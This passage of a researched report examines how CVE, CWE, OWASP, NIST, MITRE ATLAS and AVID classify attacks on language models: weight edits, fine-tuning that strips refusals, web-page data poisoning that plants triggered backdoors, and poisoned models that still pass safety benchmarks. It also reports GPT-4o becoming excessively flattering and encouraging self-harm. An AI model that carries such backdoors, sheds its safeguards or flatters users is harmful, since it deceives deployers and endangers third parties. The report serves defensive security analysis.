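The OWASP lists come closer than CVE or CWE to having a category for Case B. Respan says the 2026 poisoning entry absorbed "fine-tuning subversion", meaning the use of fine-tuning to strip safety behaviour or install triggers. The earlier supply-chain entry had a scenario of this kind, in which an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove its safety features and make it good at insurance work, ensures that it still scores well on safety tests, and uploads it for others to use. OWASP also listed research on using fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-4, a closed model.

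In the insurance scenario, the victim is a deployer who trusts the test scores. In case B, the holder removed the refusals because they wanted a model without them, so they aren't deceived, and neither is the next user if the holder shares the copy under an honest description. The 2026 category includes the technique, but its defences are for people who don't want a model altered this way, and vetting a model's source doesn't stop a holder from altering it.

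A deployer can be an unwilling party to case B. This commonly happens when a company downloads a fine-tuned model because it is good at a particular task, without realising that its safeguards are gone. OWASP's advice to test a model for the intended use, and not to rely on published benchmarks, is sound here. Asking the model a few dangerous questions will usually reveal the missing safeguards, unless the attacker has preserved refusals on familiar test questions.

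### A fallible model inside an application

The 2026 edition states its scope more firmly than earlier ones did. It covers models used as components in an application, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. A backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted falls on the boundary between the lists, because the backdoor is in the model but the damage comes from the agent. OWASP advises reading both lists.

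The project leads' main advice, which Invicti quotes, is that developers should "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Steve Wilson, the list's founder, spoke of enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

Limits on an agent's access apply whatever made it misbehave, so the advice works for altered weights as well as for the hostile prompts that "fooled" suggests. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic.

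Checking a model's answers can also help. Vectra AI describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Poisoned models with 1.3 billion weights gave 7.2% more harmful answers than clean ones, but the study's poisoned models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks. Screening answers against a structured database of medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful content. However, this method needs a reliable reference, and few deployers have one for topics such as which supplier to choose.

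Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that containment is the right approach. He told ReversingLabs that security teams would respond by adding approval steps and policy checks, but that inspection cannot make an agent secure because it generates its behaviour afresh each time. He would prefer systems that notice failures quickly and adapt. This could work well for frequent errors, but a backdoor with a rare trigger gives such a system almost nothing to learn from until the attacker uses it, so fixed limits on access seem the better protection in case C.

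The advice is much less useful to a supplier. A supplier trains one model that thousands of deployers may build into their products, and it can't set the permissions in each of them. If the supplier followed the advice literally and stopped trying to keep backdoors out, every deployer would have to contain the same defect separately. Removing the poisoned pages before training would have protected all of them. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that a model's vendor should not also build the system around it, because the vendor's checks could share the model's blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checking, but the argument has some force in case C, where the supplier doesn't know about the backdoor. The supplier is still responsible for what it trains on.

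The difficulty is greater for the public because in case B the holder builds the system around the model. The holder wants the dangerous answer, the model provides it, and nothing in that system breaks. The people the holder might harm have no say over the system's permissions or filters.

OWASP wrote the list for developers, architects and security teams working on applications, so it can fairly leave open how suppliers should train models and who should be allowed to hold the weights. The scope is broader in practice than the word "applications" suggests, because many deployers fine-tune models on their own data and can use the advice about vetting it. The list is less suitable for assessing suppliers. Respan notes that buyers and auditors treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, although OWASP is not a standards body. A supplier that reports controls for all ten risks on a questionnaire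 may have done nothing about what a holder can do with its published weights.

OWASP does have material for people who make models. OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* covers protecting data and models during development, and OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 lists data poisoning (ML02) separately from model poisoning (ML10). Vectra AI explains the distinction with federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and one of them can submit harmful changes to the model without planting harmful data. Under this distinction, case C would be data poisoning and the edited weights in case A would be model poisoning, which is a clearer split than the LLM list offers.

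The Machine Learning Security Top 10 has made little progress, though. Vectra AI still describes it as a version 0.3 draft of a 2023 edition, and an unsigned web page, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, calls it dormant. A Japanese translation of the 2025 poisoning entry, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, preserves a link to the draft's entry on transfer-learning attacks (ML07), not to either of its poisoning entries. The 2026 edition of the LLM list replaced such links with an appendix that maps its risks to nine other frameworks, and the Machine Learning Security Top 10 is not among the nine that Invicti names.

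## When the person changing the model is entitled to change it

Case B has fitted badly in CVE, CWE and the OWASP lists because all three are based on the assumption that an attacker does something the system's owner or user hasn't allowed. In case B, the person who removes the safeguards has full control of the copy and often has permission to change it.

### Authorisation, misuse and third-party harm

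Authorisation is permission from whoever controls a system to do a particular thing with it, such as searching a website. Misuse is using something for a harmful or forbidden purpose, and people can misuse things they are fully authorised to use. Third-party harm is harm to someone who neither runs nor uses the system.

Software catalogues can record flaws whose main victims are outsiders, provided the attacker lacked somebody's permission. A criminal who commits fraud with a web browser misuses it and harms a third party, but the browser has no flaw to record. An employee who opens a colleague's salary file acts without authorisation and may harm nobody outside the company. Criminals who take over home routers to flood a stranger's website with traffic mainly harm a third party, yet the flaw in the router can get a CVE number because the routers' owners never agreed to the takeover.

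*Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper about using language models to insert vulnerabilities into the code they write, distinguishes its attack from jailbreaking on similar grounds. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, and it is often unclear who the victim is. In the paper's attack, an outsider harms the user, as in cases A and C. Case B is closer to a jailbreak, although it can have real victims. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

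A model's licence is a poor guide to which uses are harmful. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause that requires businesses to have a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they offer models as a service and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. A large hosting company that served an unaltered K3 without this agreement would break the licence but might endanger nobody. The clause wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who removed the model's refusals at home.

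### Three versions of safeguard removal

The same fine-tuning can have the same effect on the weights in three situations, but the four questions that had clear answers for Django's flaw have very different answers in each.

| Question | An intruder alters a deployer's model | A customer breaks a fine-tuning service's terms | A holder changes a copy as the licence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is flawed? | Whatever let the intruder in | The supplier's screening of training examples | Nothing that distinguishes this model from other open-weight models |
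| Who was not entitled to do what? | The intruder had no right to change the deployer's files | The customer could fine-tune the model, but not for this purpose | Nobody |
| What is the repair? | Close the way in and restore the original weights | Withdraw the altered model and improve the screening | None for copies people already have |
| Who must be told? | The deployer, its users and the maker of any flawed software | The supplier | Nobody obvious |

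An attack by an intruder is easy to classify because most of the classification concerns the break-in. If the intruder got in through a flaw in the deployer's server software, the CVE record for that flaw would be the same whether they altered the weights or stole a customer list. The altered weights are part of the damage, and a deployer with a clean backup can quickly restore the originals.

The paying customer had permission to upload examples but broke a contract by uploading these. The supplier can still act, because the altered model is on its machines. A report to the supplier is therefore worthwhile even if, as under OpenAI's policy, it is unlikely to lead to a CVE number.

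No supplier can step in like this once a holder has the weights. A supplier could answer the second question by adding a licence term against removing safeguards, but the other three answers would hardly change. The supplier might sue a holder it could identify, but it couldn't repair the copy, and a security team would have nothing to patch. The missing authorisation is therefore only part of why case B fits poorly.

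### Phones, cars and safety switches

People who unlock their own phones to install unapproved software are also changing something they possess, yet the flaws they use get CVE numbers. The phone's maker meant the lock to hold even against the owner, and getting past it usually takes a bug that a malicious app could also exploit, so fixing the bug protects other owners. Removing a model's refusals takes no bug, and doing it to one copy doesn't give a stranger access to anyone else's. The comparison would fit better if a supplier advertised its safeguards as tamper-proof, an exception that the CVE rules on physical attacks suggest.

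Modifying a legally bought car is a better comparison for responsibility. An owner who refits the engine is responsible for much of what follows, and few people would call it a defect that the engine can be refitted. The comparison fails on scale and oversight. A refitted car is a single car with a number plate, and many countries inspect it regularly, whereas a holder can upload an altered model for anyone to copy. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and suppliers have no central way to monitor how people use them.

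The closest comparison is probably a safety interlock, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven when its door opens. Makers add both interlocks and a model's refusals to protect against foreseeable dangerous use, and the person who defeats one may own the product. Safety engineers try to prevent this even when the owner has the right to do it. If workers keep taping down a switch because it slows their work, a good designer makes the switch harder to tape down or removes the reason for doing it.

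But a worker who tapes down a switch mostly endangers themselves and their colleagues, and doesn't want anyone to get hurt, whereas the holder in case B may intend the harm. A machine builder can also put the switch somewhere hard to reach, while a holder can reach every weight.

### Defences that remain after release

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) divides safeguards into gating and shaping. Gating uses refusals, monitoring or restricted access to keep users from a capability the model has. Shaping keeps the model from acquiring the capability.

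Whether most gates work depends on who operates them. A supplier can publish a filter with its weights, but anyone who holds the weights can bypass it by sending prompts directly to the model. Casper and colleagues consider such filters worth releasing because many deployers want them, but trivial for a holder to disable.

The supplier of an open-weight model can't withdraw a bad release either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It couldn't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

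Casper and colleagues describe five kinds of defence that still have some value for open-weight models. They also looked for mentions of these defences in the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded models released in 2025, each from a different organisation.

| Defence | What the supplier does | Models whose documents mention it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data curation | Keeps dangerous material out of training | 6 of 10 | Seems to work for broad areas of knowledge, but not for simpler tendencies such as refusing |
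| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect | 0 | Outside testers have undone the best methods within several hundred steps |
| Tampering tests | Attacks its own model to see what a holder could do | 1 | No test suite covers every kind of attack |
| Staged release | Gives limited access first and watches for problems | 0 | Control ends when the weights are public |
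| Provenance | Marks models or traces their descent | 0 | Ordinary modifications can erase the marks |

gpt-oss was the only model with tampering tests. Suppliers may have taken measures they didn't mention, and some of the six mentions of data curation were only a few sentences long. Still, only the first two defences hinder a holder at all, and none of the ten suppliers reported using the second.

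Test results make its absence less surprising. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and tried many settings for each attack. For every model, at least one form of tampering made it far more likely to answer harmful requests while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

Developers of these defences often report that a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that outside testers needed far fewer steps to overcome them. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In their view, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning take more effort.

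### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The best results so far come from data curation. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents. The researchers discarded all of these in the strictest version, and in another they used a small classifier to recover harmless ones for the last part of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

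The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the filtered-out subject, using 300 million tokens. That is impressive compared with several hundred steps, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training. At the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, the attack takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one data-centre chip. A determined holder of the weights could afford much more, although finding suitable training text might be harder than paying for the computing.

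The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplying such information in the prompt with fine-tuning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to get more out of the discarded documents by training the model against them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their program took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed text. In simplified form, this reverses the sign in the usual update:

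w → w + cη · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the model's error on the removed text, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about one billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, after both filtering and suppression. For the smallest model, with 113 million weights, the ratio was only 3, so the method may work even better on larger models.

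Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens that model was trained on. The absolute numbers aren't comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested answers to biology questions, because a model can learn the style of medical writing faster than the facts.

Filtering can also remove useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, which is a reason to remove individual tokens instead of whole pages. Someone who holds the weights may also be able to train the model on the missing data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of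 those viruses and improved some of its dual-use abilities, which can serve both legitimate research and harm.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering out hacking knowledge is harder than filtering out knowledge of biological threats, because defenders need much of the same knowledge and ordinary programming teaches some of it. Casper and colleagues list such filtering as an open problem. Moonshot AI attempted it in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training.

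K3 had few safeguards in this area for holders to remove. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised on. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

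Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

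If the cuts were meant to make K3.1 Pro unhelpful to hackers, they failed. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Attackers could also use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

Moonshot stated a narrower aim, which was to keep an open release from extending the limits of what any model can do in hacking. It judged K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, for example when they audit old code that rarely gets a security review. The cuts are more defensible given that aim, but the defense depends on closed models staying ahead. The results for biology and medicine don't show how easily someone with the weights could train the lost hacking ability back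 in.

Moonshot's test is still useful for thinking about case B because it measured what the model can do. Once a holder of the weights has removed the refusals, that matters more than what the original model would refuse to do.

### Whether case B belongs in a security catalogue

Many AI companies do not treat harmful use as a security flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. Flaws defined by ordinary security goals, such as preventing unauthorised access, were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output and 27% for jailbreaks.

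There are also good reasons to keep case B out of the catalogues. A CVE record helps people who run a product protect themselves, but in case B the threat comes from the person running it. A record saying that a holder can remove the refusals would apply to all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, and no supplier could fix the problem. Somebody would also have to judge the holder's purpose, because a safety researcher may remove refusals to study them. On this view, whether a model is safe enough to release is a matter for product-safety rules and public policy, and adding case B to the catalogues would make them worse without making anyone safer.

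The opposing worry, which already came up in connection with OWASP's list, is that a supplier could work through all the catalogues without having to consider what its model will do for someone who holds the weights and has removed its refusals. Only one of the ten suppliers that Casper and colleagues checked had reported testing for this. Piao and colleagues found that vendors' policies concentrate on technical flaws, while most of the public incidents they examined concerned harmful content.

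Those findings don't show that the catalogues are to blame. Casper and colleagues point to weak commercial incentives and immature methods, and a new catalogue entry would fix neither. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for tampering and Moonshot measured its cuts, though no entry in these catalogues required it. But they are only two suppliers, and a routine question before release might prompt others to consider checks they haven't thought about.

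The case against a CVE record is stronger, because there would be no repair to offer and no affected user to warn. A release checklist could address much of the opposing worry without one. It could include questions for the supplier about what its model can do once the refusals are removed, and how much fine-tuning it takes to restore any knowledge the supplier left out. Researchers have already measured both for some models, and neither answer depends on whether the person holding the model had permission to change it. Among existing schemes, these questions would most likely fit in one designed for machine learning, such as NIST's, which already has a separate category for misuse.

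## Classifications designed for machine learning

NIST's misuse category is part of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy the agency released in March 2025. It classifies attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data, and leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding software to existing security taxonomies. MITRE's ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also describe attacks on machine learning. All four schemes can classify attacks on training, which CWE largely cannot, but only NIST's has a category written for case B.

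### Stage, goal, access and knowledge

NIST separates predictive models, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as language models. It then describes an attack in four ways:

- **Stage.** The attacker acts during training or after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity by making it produce what the attacker wants, or compromise privacy. For generative models there is a fourth goal, enabling misuse.
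- **Access.** The attacker may control training data, the model's weights, or documents that the model reads while in use. Some attackers can only send prompts.
- **Knowledge.** This ranges from "white-box" (full knowledge of the system) to "black-box" (little or none).

In case C, the outsider controls some training data and uses it to violate the model's integrity. NIST calls this backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). For predictive models, NIST adds that a backdoor attack needs a second kind of access, because the trigger has to reach the finished model. How the trigger reaches the model matters for any backdoor, because far more people can set it off if it works from a web page that an agent reads than if a user has to type it.

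Case A is supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051), in which attackers offer maliciously designed models for others to build on. NIST's definitions are not quite consistent on whether poisoning includes editing a trained model. The glossary defines all poisoning as happening during training, while the main text describes model poisoning as directly modifying a trained model. A ROME edit fits only the main text's description.

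NIST calls case B "fine-tuning circumvention", which means fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals or other built-in safety measures. The taxonomy mentions public fine-tuning services and open weights together as ways to gain control of a model. A customer who breaks a service's terms would therefore get the same label as a holder of open weights who follows the licence.

The label also doesn't depend on what the holder plans to do with the model. Vassilev and colleagues explain that people use much the same techniques to get around restrictions whatever misuse they have in mind, so a taxonomy can cover the techniques without listing the harms. Nobody has to judge the holder's purpose before using the label, which removes one objection to putting case B in a security catalogue.

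NIST's definition of misuse is still an imperfect fit, because it refers to getting around restrictions imposed by the system's "owner", and it is unclear who counts as the owner of a downloaded copy. If it is the holder, the holder has only changed their own restrictions. The mention of open weights suggests that NIST meant the supplier's restrictions.

Fine-tuning circumvention also has no number of its own. NIST added an index of numbered attacks to the 2025 edition, partly so that other documents could refer to them, according to Cisco, two of whose staff are co-authors. The technique appears in the glossary and in NIST's diagram of attacks on generative models, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse. Someone reporting case B could cite only NISTAML.04, the number for misuse in general.

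### ATLAS and the attacker's steps

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes what attackers do to AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is an aim, such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics.

ATLAS also contains case studies of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite one about VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family, which led to that family being misclassified. The attack shows that people have poisoned training data outside a laboratory, but it is only partly like case C. VirusTotal's system kept learning from new submissions, as did the systems in Vassilev and colleagues' other two real-world examples, whereas the pages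 in case C have to get into a model's training data before the model is released.

In case A, the attacker acquires a public model, alters it and publishes the result, and ATLAS has techniques for these steps. Altering the model falls under Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000). According to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model*, a page in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, this technique includes changing weights directly, and the effect may be limited to "targeted topics, concepts, or facts". This description fits a ROME edit well. Publishing the altered model falls under Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058), which MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Models* defines to include an altered version of an existing open-source model.

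An analyst could justify giving Case C any one of three labels, or all three. The most obvious is Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), which MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* describes as planting a hidden vulnerability that a trigger activates later. Poison AI Model includes training a model on poisoned data, and Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019) covers making such data public, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*.

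Poison AI Model covers what the holder does in case B, since its definition includes "further fine-tuning the model". However, MITRE wrote ATLAS for organisations defending their own systems. For example, ATLAS describes the Impact tactic as an attempt to manipulate, disrupt or destroy "your AI systems and data". The holder in case B isn't attacking anybody's AI system, so the case fits the category only if one wrongly assumes that they are.

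ATLAS changes quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported that more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques were added during a phase of work that ended in April 2026. They also reported a move to monthly releases. Frequent releases help MITRE keep up with new attacks, but an analyst comparing old and new reports has to check which techniques existed when each was written.

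### The AI Exchange and AVID

The OWASP AI Exchange separates threats during a system's development from threats at run time, when the system is in use. Its *Development-time threats* divides poisoning by where the attacker intervenes, which can be the data, the developer's own environment or a model obtained from someone else.

Case A belongs in the last group, which OWASP calls supply-chain model poisoning. Case C is data poisoning for the supplier, but it is supply-chain model poisoning for a deployer who receives the finished model, because OWASP's category includes supplied models that an attacker altered through their data.

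Two labels are helpful here because the supplier and the deployer can take different measures against the problem. OWASP points out that whoever obtains a model can't protect its weights when an attacker manipulates them. The deployer has to rely on measures such as checking suppliers and limiting the damage a misbehaving model can do.

A catalogue can classify an attack correctly and still give poor advice on defending against it. One defence OWASP suggests against data poisoning is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if those are few. But extra clean text didn't stop the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and it strengthened the one that Clarke and colleagues studied.

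In all three of OWASP's poisoning threats, an attacker interferes with a model that somebody else will rely on, so case B doesn't fit any of them.

AVID classifies problems by their effect and by the development stage at which they arise. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of effect (security, ethics and performance) and six stages, from understanding the business need to deployment. Under security, case A fits "model compromise", a type of supply-chain compromise, and case C fits "data poisoning".

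None of AVID's security categories describes case B well, but someone could file the resulting harm, for instance under physical safety, which AVID counts as part of performance. Classifying by effect works whether or not the holder had permission. But there would be nothing to file until the model had caused or threatened some particular harm, and the entry wouldn't show that anyone had removed a safeguard.

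The stage can be difficult to assign. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID report about a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" was biased by the country named. The report gives the stage as deployment, although the model probably learned the bias in training and deployment may just be when someone noticed it.

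### The cases side by side

The table compares the three software lists with the NIST and ATLAS schemes. The OWASP numbers are from the 2026 edition unless the cell gives another year.

| | CVE | CWE | OWASP LLM list | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** an edited model under a lookalike name | None that clearly applies | CWE-345 and CWE-829, for the deployer's failure to check | LLM04 Supply Chain and LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) and Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058) |
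| **Case B:** a holder removes the safeguards | None, unless the supplier claimed they would survive fine-tuning | None | LLM05 covers the technique but assumes an unwilling user | Fine-tuning circumvention, under misuse (NISTAML.04) | Poison AI Model covers the technique but assumes a victim's system |
| **Case C:** web pages plant a backdoor | A vulnerability in the supplier's model, given evidence and a security impact | CWE-912 for the result, none for the cause | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) |
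| **Unsafe model loading** | A vulnerability in the loading software, such as CVE-2025-32434 | CWE-502 | LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning | None | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) |

Unsafe model loading is the reverse of case B. CVE and CWE record it precisely, but NIST deliberately leaves it out because it resembles an ordinary software attack. ATLAS includes it because MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* covers malware that runs when someone loads a model, but ATLAS puts poisoned weights in a narrower entry under that one. A security team that used only NIST's taxonomy would miss the one attack in the table that a software update reliably fixes.

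### What the machine-learning schemes lack

NISTAML.023 identifies backdoor poisoning in general, much as a CWE number would, so two unrelated backdoored models would share it. AVID numbers individual cases, but Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities on its website, none from later than 2023, and 10 reports. CVE has gained more records than that on an average day in 2026. ATLAS's case studies also describe individual attacks, but there were only 33 in September 2025.

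The NIST and ATLAS categories also don't list affected products or versions, and the exact version of a model can matter a great deal. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after a user quantises it with a common method. A useful warning would have to distinguish between the full-precision and quantised copies, which the category "model poisoning" doesn't do.

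Neither scheme gives severity scores. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately left open how organisations should weigh the risks. ATLAS assigns each technique a maturity level, which it defines as the strength of the evidence that people use the technique. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in research. Maturity can't substitute for a severity score, because a feasible technique could do more damage than a well-established one.

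Security software can read ATLAS because MITRE also publishes the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats. A team could use it to label alerts, but a vulnerability scanner needs something different to look for, such as a product name, version or checksum. MITRE's D3FEND is meant to connect attacks to defences through the files and other "artifacts" that both involve, but it lists none for the five ATLAS techniques about poisoned or manipulated models and data.

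OWASP recommends an AI bill of materials, an inventory that records the origin, version and checksum of each model in a product, along with any adapters. CycloneDX, an OWASP standard for such inventories, has a component type for machine-learning models. If a CVE record named a backdoored model, a deployer with a good inventory could search for every product that contained it. OWASP cautions that the inventory "blocks nothing" until an organisation builds a check that uses it.

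### Measuring what the schemes cover

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (December 2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues collected 93 threats to machine learning and looked for ones that ATLAS lacked. They took 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract attackers' methods, the weaknesses they exploited and the stages of development they targeted from more than 300 papers.

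The researchers reported several threats that were missing from ATLAS, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and the leakage of data that a model had memorised. This is reasonable evidence that ATLAS was incomplete, but it doesn't show how incomplete, because the 93 threats aren't a representative sample and more than a quarter of them came from ATLAS. A theft reported as missing might also be a new example of something ATLAS already includes, since its Exfiltration tactic covers stealing AI models and information about them.

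The automated method is harder to trust on details. Foundjem and colleagues conclude that convolutional neural networks, a design used mostly for images, are among attackers' most common targets, and they give GPT-2 as an example, but GPT-2 is a language model with a different design, the transformer. This error, which a specialist would be unlikely to make, directly affects the finding about which models attackers target. The list of threats is more useful than the rankings because readers can look up each threat in the paper that described it.

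Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset with ATLAS in its name, in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. ATLAS had published only 33 case studies by September 2025, so most of the 500 can't have been incidents documented there, and the percentages are weak evidence of what attackers do in practice.

A count of threats also can't show whether people apply a scheme consistently. To check this, researchers could give several analysts the same attack descriptions and compare the labels they choose. Case C would be a good test for ATLAS because three ATLAS labels plausibly fit it.

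### Whether more schemes mean less agreement

There is good evidence that adding classifications has made labels less consistent. OWASP's AI Exchange matches data poisoning to the NIST section on targeted poisoning. NIST uses that term for attacks on a small number of chosen inputs and covers backdoors in the next section, but OWASP treats "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms. Anyone who followed OWASP's link for case C would arrive at the wrong NIST category.

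The schemes also disagree about broader questions:

- **A malicious document that a model retrieves while answering.** The AI Exchange counts this as data poisoning. Under NIST's definitions it is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls something the model reads in use and doesn't affect its training.
- **False information that enters training data by accident.** The AI Exchange considers this outside the scope of security. OWASP's own LLM list has included unsafe processes as well as attackers since its 2026 edition.
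- **"Model poisoning".** NIST uses the term when an attacker controls the model itself, which excludes case C. ATLAS's Poison AI Model includes training on poisoned data, so it covers case C.

These disagreements matter most when counting incidents. A count of "data poisoning" incidents could rise or fall depending on whether it used the AI Exchange's classification or NIST's, even if the attacks were the same. People may also leave the labels out. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports in the AI Incident Database contain only basic details because contributors seldom complete the optional fields for classifying harm.

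Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, told Cisco that taxonomies organise what people know about attacks and improve communication in a fast-moving field. People can use different schemes to organise this knowledge. NIST's categories help them work out what access an attacker needs, and ATLAS's help them follow an attack from one step to the next. To communicate, though, they need to know which scheme a label comes from. An identifier such as AML.T0020 is therefore safer in a report than the words "data poisoning", especially with the scheme's version beside it.

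CVE's founders faced a similar disagreement in 1999 and avoided it by giving each flaw a number and leaving classification to others. The same approach would suit case C. If a backdoored model had a CVE number, one analyst could file it under NISTAML.023 and another under AML.T0018.000, and both would still know they were discussing the same model.

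## How scores and incident counts set defensive priorities

If a backdoored model had a CVE number, a security team would still have to decide how soon to act on it. Teams often have thousands of open records and sort them by CVSS score. Many also consult rankings such as OWASP's to decide which kinds of problem deserve tests and tools. Altered models can therefore get low priority even when a catalogue covers them.

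### Three scores for one model file

Version 3.1 of CVSS gives very different scores to three problems that can arise when a deployer downloads a model file from a public site. The file might run an attacker's code when software opens it, which is unsafe model loading. Its weights might contain a backdoor. Or the file might be exactly what the supplier published, and the deployer might then fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests.

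The formula is the one behind the 9.1 for Django's flaw. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets it out in two parts:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

D = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

E, the ease of attack, depends on the attacker's route (AV), the attack's complexity (AC), the privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a victim has to do something (UI). D is the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is E + D, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If D is 0, the score is 0, however easy the attack is.

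Scorers write their answers as a string called a vector. In the vectors below, AV:N means the attack comes over a network, PR:N means the attacker needs no account, UI:R means a victim has to act, here by downloading and opening the file, and S:U means the damage stays within the flawed component.

| Problem | Vector | E | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84 | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87 | 8.8 |
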